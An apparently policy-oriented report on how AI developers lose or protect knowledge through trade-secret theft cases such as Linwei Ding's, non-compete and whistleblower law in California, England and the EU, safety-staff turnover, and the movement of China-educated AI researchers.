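While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

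Ding's lawyers argued that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees could open them. One of them said, "Google chose openness over security" (The Hacker News, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup*, 2026). But on 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. The verdict suggests that a developer can share documents widely among its staff without losing protection, although a jury's decision does not bind later courts.

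The espionage convictions failed because the prosecution's best evidence of a link to the Chinese state dated from months after the copying. Ding finished copying the files in April 2023. That autumn, he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

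Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his theft continued until December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. But Chhabria said they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

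To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove that, when he took the files, he intended or knew that a foreign government or an organisation it controlled would benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* wrongly attributes the result to their failure to prove that he "was working for China", which the charges did not require.

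On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence for three months of home confinement. Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the conduct.

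That range is very low for secrets that prosecutors linked to national security. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, which is hard to calculate when the owner keeps its files and no competing product reaches the market. Even one judge can describe the same conduct in different ways. In his August order, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

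By comparison, another Bay Area engineer, Chenguang Gong, was sentenced to 46 months in prison after pleading guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, the Justice Department reports. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, and the stolen technology included systems for detecting missile launches.

In the Ding case, the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). An appeals court could restore the jury's verdict on those counts. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

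### When a rival hires the employee

Google had records of the copying on its own network. It is much harder to prove what a rival learned from someone it hired, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI.

xAI first sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking confidential information to OpenAI. In September 2025, about a month later, it sued OpenAI itself. It alleged that OpenAI had hired Li, another engineer and a finance executive to obtain secrets about its chatbot Grok, including source code, according to Brittain, in *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment.

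Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's complaint in February 2026 but allowed a revised one. On 15 June she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile it. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that she found xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* explains that asking a candidate about previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal trade secrets.

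The ruling did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI's claim against him is a separate case, and he denies wrongdoing.

The decision puts former employers in a difficult position because the best evidence that a rival used a secret is usually in the rival's own files, which a company normally can't access until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. But with a lower standard for complaints, any company losing staff could use a lawsuit to search a competitor's records and frighten other employees into staying.

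On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its devices subsidiary io Products, and Tang Tan and Chang Liu, who had both left Apple for OpenAI. According to Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, Apple claims that OpenAI staff used a stolen Apple laptop and an authentication bug to access its information, and that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues. Apple describes this as a court order, while Larson calls the agreement voluntary.

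On 27 November, OpenAI filed counterclaims about an employee who had returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI. It alleges that he moved more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and presented details of an unreleased product to senior Apple executives (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026). Based on the timing, OpenAI suspects that he joined the company to get the documents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's confidential information through him.

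No court has tested either side's claims, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027. The allegations concern consumer devices, so they are limited evidence of how model weights or safety findings leak. But one of OpenAI's complaints could apply to almost any technology company. OpenAI says Apple encourages staff to work on personal Apple devices and accounts, then stops them from separating work files from private ones in an orderly way when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. A developer that wants to distinguish theft from files kept by accident therefore needs to keep work off personal accounts from the start.

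### How far US law reaches abroad

Section 1837 of title 18 limits when federal trade-secret law applies to conduct abroad. The law would have applied to Ding even if he had done everything in China, because he had a green card. If a Chinese citizen worked in San Francisco on an O-1 visa and then went home, the law would cover a theft of trade secrets by that person only if someone had done something in the United States to further it.

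Motorola's suit against the Chinese radio maker Hytera is the leading case on what counts as furthering a trade-secret theft in the United States. In 2008 Hytera recruited engineers from Motorola's operation in Malaysia, who brought source code and thousands of technical documents with them. A Chicago jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million in 2020, and the trial judge later reduced the award.

In July 2024, the Seventh Circuit rejected Hytera's argument on appeal that the DTSA did not cover its sales outside the United States. The court held that section 1837 applies to civil lawsuits as well as prosecutions, and that Hytera had furthered the misappropriation in the United States by promoting products containing the secrets at trade shows there. Motorola could therefore recover Hytera's profits from worldwide sales made after the DTSA took effect in May 2016. The court upheld $135.8 million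 in compensation under the DTSA and twice that in exemplary damages.

The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but judges in California can choose whether to follow it. A foreign AI company might meet the test by selling American customers a model built with stolen methods. But if a returning employee disclosed the methods in Beijing and the company sells only at home, it may have done nothing in the United States that furthered the theft.

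A developer that wins damages in an American court may struggle to collect them abroad. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce American civil judgments. They have enforced a few on the basis of reciprocity, but a large award with punitive damages against a Chinese technology company would be difficult to enforce. A 1980 statute bars British courts from enforcing foreign awards of multiple damages.

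A US judgment is most useful against a company that has assets in the United States or wants to keep selling there. Enforcing one elsewhere can be harder, as Motorola found with Hytera. Motorola obtained an order in London freezing some of Hytera's assets, partly on evidence that Hytera's representatives had talked in settlement negotiations about moving assets out of reach. The Court of Appeal lifted the order in 2021 because the rules protecting settlement talks made those remarks inadmissible.

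The US government has started to use sanctions against people and companies that courts cannot reach. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act lets it sanction foreign people and companies over significant thefts of US trade secrets. The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October the State Department used it against Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four others. The department said one of the four, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

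Sanctions can cut a foreign company off from American banks and assets without a trial. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the firm, MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan and says it had no warning. The penalties took effect without a jury having to weigh that denial. But sanctions do not retrieve any information, and they may have little effect on a company with no American business.

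### Leaving for a competitor in California and England

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code generally prevents an employer from delaying a departing employee's new job because of what the employee knows. It voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has applied this rule regardless of where and when the employee signed the contract, and employers can be sued for trying to enforce a void clause.

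California courts also reject the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which some other states accept. It lets a judge keep someone out of a job because they could not do it without drawing on their former employer's secrets. A California appeals court refused to adopt it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would impose a non-compete clause after the fact, without the employee's agreement. An employer in California therefore needs evidence that the person took or threatens to use something specific.

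Developers' other contractual tools also have limits. In 2018, a California court struck down a clause that barred former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year, and in 2020 another refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that the employee could hardly work in his field again. OpenAI is now challenging similar terms in Apple's contracts.

English law allows a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Judges look at the employee's seniority, what they know and how long that knowledge will stay valuable. The employer does not have to pay the former employee during a non-compete. Many companies also use "garden leave", a notice period during which the employee receives full pay but stays away from work and may not start another job.

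Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind in London was using non-competes of six months for some staff working on its Gemini models and up to a year for senior researchers. Some received pay during the non-compete period. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

At the pace of progress between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds in a year. After a year's delay between jobs, a researcher's knowledge of their former company's methods may therefore be largely out of date. Their general skill lasts much longer, although it can decline without practice. A delay therefore protects recent secrets without a court having to decide which of the researcher's memories are secrets.

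The protection is weaker if the researcher moves to San Francisco. An English court can still order someone within its jurisdiction to respect the clause, or award damages for breaking it, but a California court would very probably refuse to enforce the clause. DeepMind's restrictions may therefore be more effective at keeping a researcher from joining a London start-up than from joining OpenAI at its headquarters.

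Britain may limit non-competes further. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed capping them at three months but never passed the law to do it. In November 2025 the Labour government published new options, including a cap on length, a complete ban, and a ban for workers below a certain salary, and took comments until February 2026. The 2023 plan would not have restricted paid notice periods. If a new law also left them unrestricted, a wealthy developer could replace part of a non-compete with longer garden leave, in which a departing researcher stays on salary but does not work during the notice period.

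| | California | England |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete after leaving | Void, with narrow exceptions | Valid if reasonable; courts rarely accept more than a year |
| Inevitable disclosure | Rejected | Less needed, because an employer can use a non-compete |
| Long paid notice | Hard to use as a bar on joining a rival | Common for senior staff |
| Trade secrets | Protected for as long as they stay secret | Protected for as long as they stay secret |

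### Reporting a danger to the authorities

Secrecy duties can also silence people who know that a model is dangerous. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms.

In the US, section 1833(b) protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers both current and former employees. If an employer leaves the immunity out of its confidentiality agreements and never tells an employee about it, the employer cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee under the DTSA.

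The condition about a violation of law is a serious limit, because a model can be dangerous without breaking any rule. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a tester who believes the company skipped a promised test can report a suspected violation. It also bans retaliation and forbids contracts that stop covered staff from reporting a serious danger, even if no rule has been broken. But it refers to employees and does not expressly mention former employees.

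The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, expressly including former workers, who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is not an unlawful disclosure of a trade secret.

These protections work poorly across borders. Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco believes her employer is hiding a dangerous result and sends technical details to one of the following:

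| Recipient | US trade-secret immunity | SB 53 protection from retaliation | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Yes, in confidence and about a suspected violation | Yes, if she works on critical risks | No |
| The EU's AI Office | No | Recipient not listed | Yes for a breach of the AI Act, but hard to enforce in California |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Recipient not listed | No |
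| A newspaper | No | No | Only in limited cases, such as an imminent public danger |

Section 1833(b) lists only American officials. A report to a foreign authority may still be lawful if it contains no trade secrets, but the tester would lack the certainty that immunity provides. Section 1831 could even expose her to prosecution. It covers anyone who passes on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, and does not distinguish a hostile intelligence service from an allied safety regulator. Prosecutors would have little reason to bring such a case, and a court might well hold that receiving a safety warning is not the kind of benefit Congress meant, but a tester deciding whether to contact EU authorities cannot be sure of either.

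She would be safer describing the danger without the technical details, or reporting it to an American authority and asking it to warn its foreign counterparts. The second option helps only if the authority acts. A colleague in her company's Paris office could send the AI Office the full details of a suspected AI Act breach and turn to French courts to protect her job.

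## What happens to safety expertise when staff leave or rotate?

When a safety researcher leaves a frontier developer, the company keeps her code, reports and test results but loses her judgement. She may have been the person who could tell whether a model lacked a dangerous ability or the testers had stopped looking too soon. How much of that judgement her colleagues can recover depends on what she wrote down and whether anyone else had learned to do the same work.

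### Why documents do not replace people

Some of the best evidence comes from weapons programmes, where later teams struggled to use even detailed records. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether the ability to build nuclear weapons could disappear if designers stopped passing on their skills. They examined the history of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory and the spread of the bomb to other countries. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the study.

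The physicists who began work on the atomic bomb badly underestimated the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

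By the 1980s nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on experience to decide which results to trust. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but couldn't. Interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that there were between fifty and seventy good American designers in the late 1980s.

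Other countries also found that documents were not enough. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain needed five, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. The time each country took includes producing the nuclear material, so it does not measure how long design alone would have taken. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had reason to stress their reliance on practical experience, although the minority who favoured a ban agreed that they relied on it. The first foreign tests also all seem to have succeeded. Outsiders can therefore rebuild lost skills, but doing so may take nearly as much effort as acquiring them the first time.

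The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In an interview for Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories said that the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. According to Gusterson (2005), the laboratories responded by making training longer and more formal and recording designers' knowledge more carefully. New supercomputers and experimental facilities helped them train another generation. However, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports, without quoting any of them by name, that senior managers say confidence in the weapons still rests on expert judgement. Simulated practice can apparently preserve part of a skill.

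Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reached similar conclusions about biological weapons. She compared the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including those of South Africa and the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Success depended on how a programme organised and managed its work, as well as on having the right information and experts. Secrecy hindered the programmes by restricting how knowledge spread among their own staff.

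Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received full instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the Russian designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years.

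She also distinguishes personal skill from communal knowledge, which a team creates by working together and no member fully possesses. When a team splits up, its members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. A company can therefore lose expertise by reorganising a team, even if nobody resigns.

These programmes differed in funding, leadership and political pressure as well as in tacit knowledge, so the comparisons cannot show how much of each delay came from missing skill. But even competent people with good documents repeatedly needed years of practice or help from the original team.

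### Which AI safety work is similar?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities depends on similar judgement, which may be spread across a team. One member may know the biology while another remembers how earlier models behaved. Responding to an incident also takes experience, because someone has to decide quickly which of many alarms matter.

Developers can preserve other safety work much more completely. They can copy an evaluation suite, a classifier's training code or a full log exactly, and a newcomer can rerun an old test on the same model to check that the results match. Weapons factories never had this advantage, because successive batches of material always differed slightly. AI testers can often try an idea in an afternoon, while a weapons designer might wait years for a test. A new AI tester should therefore need much less than five years to become useful.

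The files a company keeps after staff leave become less useful as models change. A test that worked on last year's model may be too easy for this year's, or the new model may fail it for an unrelated reason. The old code still runs, but to write a better version, the company needs someone who understands why it was written that way.

An AI assistant that searches old code and discussions could help when staff leave or rotate. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, writing about biological weapons, argues that people without expertise cannot tell whether an AI system's instructions are right. This is less of a problem for ordinary programming, where a newcomer can run the code and see whether it works, but it remains serious for safety tests, because a badly designed test can run without errors and still miss the danger.

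### How quickly do organisations forget?

*Learning and Forgetting* (Lanier Benkard, 2000) estimates that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year while building its TriStar airliners. The estimate is based on the labour needed to build each aircraft, which fell as the company built more of them but rose again when production slowed.

In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple found even faster forgetting in American wartime shipyards. They estimated that a yard would retain only about 3 percent of its accumulated knowledge after a year without production. Peter Thompson later re-examined the shipyards and found much slower forgetting. These estimates combine several causes, including lack of practice and changes in the product, so they do not show how much knowledge left with departing workers.

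In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman studied four years of data from 268 stores in a retail chain. Stores that lost more staff generally had lower profit margins and worse customer service, but turnover did no measurable harm in stores whose managers followed standard procedures closely. This suggests that written procedures can protect routine work from turnover, though those managers may also have been better in other ways.

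Software projects are a closer comparison, because their code and history survive when people leave. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 16 percent of them, all the main developers had left at some point, and only 41 percent of those projects survived by attracting new ones. Some of the others may have stopped being worth maintaining, and a company, unlike a volunteer project, can pay someone to take over. Even so, a complete record of the code did not guarantee that anyone would continue the work.

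A developer with good documentation and disciplined managers can probably keep its routine safety checks going when staff leave or rotate, but it could lose more when the people who design new tests leave.

### How many people leave frontier developers?

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of each company's new hires were still there two years later. The Anthropic figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

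The data company Zeki Data has newer estimates of a different measure, the number of researchers and advanced engineers each company hires for every one who leaves, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki tracked 20,900 such people at ten companies, also using public information.

| Company | Two-year retention, compiled by the investor SignalFire | Yearly departures this implies | Hires per leaver, from Nolan |
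|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta (whole company for retention) | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The yearly figures assume that people leave at a constant rate. They cover employees of all kinds, and LinkedIn profiles can be wrong or out of date.

Hires per leaver is a poor measure of how much expertise a company loses, because it depends heavily on growth. Suppose a company loses 100 people a year. If it hires 1,200 one year and 200 the next, the ratio drops from 12 to 2 even though the same number left. DeepMind's ratio fell by about this much between 2023 and 2026, so slower hiring could explain part of the fall.

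Neither set of figures separates safety staff from other employees, and a company's average can hide heavy losses in one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within the year. That is a much faster loss than SignalFire's figure for OpenAI as a whole, but it is one former employee's estimate and depends on whose work he included.

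Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, left in November.

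The departures continued in 2026. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic in January. In February, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned, and OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its preparations for severe risks. OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month.

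A list like this cannot give a departure rate, because news reports concentrate on senior people. It also leaves out new recruits. But it shows that OpenAI broke up three safety-related teams in less than two years, which could destroy shared knowledge even where most members stayed at the company.

DeepMind's work on protein structure offers a comparison from outside safety. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left the company, and that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026. Anyone can still run AlphaFold2 because DeepMind released the code and the trained model, but the team that knew how to build it is no longer intact.

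### How many people should know a secret?

A company can protect itself against departures by teaching a secret technique to more people, but each of them could leak it. Suppose 20 percent of staff leave each year, the rate that SignalFire's figures imply for Meta, and each person who knows the technique has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking it. The table shows what could happen over two years if the company trains no replacements.

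| People who know the technique | Chance that all of them have left | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% |

These numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that each person leaves or leaks independently of the others and that someone who resigns remains as likely to leak as someone who stays.

Teaching a second person reduces the chance of losing the technique by 23 percentage points and adds about 2 points to the chance of a leak. The company should therefore teach a second person unless a leak would be more than about 12 times as harmful as losing the technique. A third person is worth adding only if a leak would be less than about 4 times as harmful, and a fourth only if less than about 1.6 times as harmful.

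A developer that cares about safety should teach protective methods widely, because a leak may do the public no harm. A leaked way past a model's safeguards could be very harmful if the company hasn't yet fixed the flaw, but losing the knowledge matters little after the fix, so one or two people and a sealed written record may be enough to preserve it. The hardest case is a method for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because both a loss and a leak could be serious.

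Staff often leave together, because they follow a respected manager to a new company or resign over the same decision. If only one team knows a safety technique, and there is a 10 percent chance that the whole team will leave together, the risk of losing the technique is at least 10 percent however many team members are trained in it. The company would do better to train someone in another team, even though this requires an exception to the compartments that limit who knows what.

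### Handovers, rotation and secondment

In an overlapping handover, a successor works beside the current expert for weeks or months before taking over. The expert can pass on habits that neither of them would think to write down, as the Russian designers did at Stepnogorsk. Only one more person learns the secret, but the company has to pay two people for one job.

Many companies start the handover too late. When someone resigns to join a rival, the security team has good reason to cut off their access immediately, and an employee on paid notice may have to stay away from work. A developer can avoid this conflict between security and handover by training a deputy long before anyone resigns. If there is no deputy, the successor can operate the systems while the departing expert watches and explains, so the expert does not need to log in.

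Planned rotation moves people between teams every year or two, so that several people can do each job. It can also reveal undocumented steps when a newcomer asks why the team does something. Misconduct may be harder to hide when someone else regularly takes over the work, which helps security, but each move also adds another person who knows sensitive material.

Frequent rotation can also prevent staff from becoming experts. If a tester needs a year to learn a job and moves after 18 months, the company gets only six months of expert work from them. The company could keep a few permanent members in each specialist team and rotate the rest. That would also preserve some of the team's shared knowledge.

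In a secondment, a developer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could gain a tester who knows how frontier models behave. The employee could return to the developer understanding how officials judge evidence and having seen a wider range of models.

That wider experience creates a conflict of interest. A secondee who tests a rival's unreleased model may learn things her employer would want to know. She also should not evaluate her own employer's model. The institute could restrict her to shared methods or published models, but she would then be less useful and learn less. If she takes unpublished American technology to London, the usual export rules also apply.

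American agencies also have fewer options for borrowing staff from companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main basis for temporary exchanges with outside organisations, covers universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, but not commercial developers. Governments often hire experts outright instead. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the British institute. A permanent hire has a weaker conflict of interest than a secondee, but the developer may never get the expertise back.

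### When a departure makes other developers safer

A researcher who changes jobs can use the same safety skills at the new company, while former colleagues who share those skills continue to use them at the old one. Whether the move improves safety overall depends on how many experts each company already has.

Suppose, under the table's assumptions, that one of company A's four specialists moves to company B, which has none. The chance that A loses all its specialists within two years rises from 2 to 5 percent, while B has a 64 percent chance of still having one after two years. If both companies build similarly capable models, this is clearly a gain. But if A has only one specialist, who moves to B when B already has three, A loses the skill completely and B's risk of losing it within two years falls only from 5 to 2 percent.

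Known staff moves suggest that expertise may be concentrating at Anthropic. According to SignalFire figures reported by Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki's more recent data show that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months joined Anthropic. If safety staff follow the same pattern, many are joining a company that already has a large safety team. They may do better work alongside many other specialists, but a developer with few safety staff would gain more from each of them.

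Nolan reports that newer developers are also expanding abroad, including Mistral AI in Europe and Sakana AI and Sarvam AI in Asia. An experienced safety researcher could make a large difference at such a company, but she would have to adapt her methods to its models, and one person without colleagues or computing time may achieve little. Her impact also depends on having the authority to delay a release.

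Most major developers now use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a protective method. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version together in 2017. Two of those researchers, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, and Paul Christiano went on to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Publication and job changes both helped the method spread, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

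The first employer may also benefit. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor companies that lost engineers became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired them, probably because former colleagues stay in touch or at least follow each other's work. Patents are public, however, so the study does not show that unpublished safety findings flow back in the same way.

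A departure is more likely to do harm when the researcher knows about weaknesses that the former employer has not yet fixed. It may also do harm when a safety method the researcher knows makes models more capable, because the method could help a careless developer release a powerful model sooner.

Publishing protective methods would make all developers less dependent on hiring each other's staff, but some companies have become more secretive. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and that work exposing weaknesses in its products had become harder to publish. Zeki's founder says DeepMind's staff losses worsened over the same period. The stricter rules may have contributed, but current and former employees also mention better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of getting shares in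 OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies go public.

Secrecy also limits what a departing researcher can pass on, since trade-secret law may stop her from using an unpublished method in her new job. If her former employer publishes the method, she can use it openly and teach her new colleagues the parts the paper leaves out.

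## Do restrictions on foreign staff keep knowledge in or push it out?

A developer that refuses to hire foreign researchers keeps its secrets from them, but their skills may go to a competitor. If it shuts out foreign researchers who already work there, they may leave and take what they have learned with them. Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends on how much the developer relies on these researchers, how many would leave, and how much damage one of them could do. Published figures cover AI researchers in general, but none cover the staff of a frontier developer.

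### What the workforce figures count

The widely quoted claim that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET listed the top 100 US-based researchers for 2010 to 2021 by number of AI papers, by citations and by h-index (a measure that combines the two). The three lists contained 217 different people. CSET classified 70 percent of them as "foreign-born or foreign-educated", including 50 from China and 14 from India.

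This definition can include someone born in Ohio who took a master's degree in England, or someone who became a US citizen decades ago. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status, although its web summary shortens the finding to "born abroad". About three-quarters of the 217 held university posts while publishing, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. The figure is therefore a better description of the senior academics who built the field than of the engineers who train models today.

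*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the think tank MacroPolo, covers a younger group, researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, and found that 47 percent of the researchers in 2022 had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent in 2019. According to MacroPolo's methodology note, the 2022 figures come from a sample of 867 authors with a margin of error of 7 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

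MacroPolo closed in 2025, and researchers at Carnegie China have continued its work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. By 2025, 57 percent had first degrees from China and 13 percent from the United States. China had also overtaken the United States as a place of work, with 41 percent of authors against 34 percent.

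Ma and Yang put the balance of AI researchers between the United States and China at 30 to 1, but press reports of this figure were ambiguous. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) says the one researcher made "the reverse move", and The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) refers to "the opposite journey". Readers could easily conclude that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay in America.

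The study explains that its 2022 ratio of 46 to 1 compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. A Peking University graduate who spends ten years at Google and then joins ByteDance in Beijing is on neither side of the ratio, so it doesn't measure how many people return.

Authors with Chinese first degrees outnumber those with American ones by more than four to one, which also affects the ratio. After adjusting for this, a China-educated author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as a US-educated author was to work in China.

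Some figures in circulation about China-educated researchers are probably wrong. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 percent of researchers at recent leading conferences had first degrees from China and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both numbers appear in *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page of unclear origin, which also states that 11 percent of China-educated researchers work in China. The Carnegie Endowment study puts that share at 69 percent. Its figure is preferable because its methods and sample are much better documented.

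### Who stays and who leaves

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies.

These six years included a pandemic, visa delays and a federal campaign against Chinese espionage, so an 87 percent stay rate suggests that established researchers are hard to drive away. But the ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at some of China's top universities. One of the companies is Yang Zhilin's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now build on.

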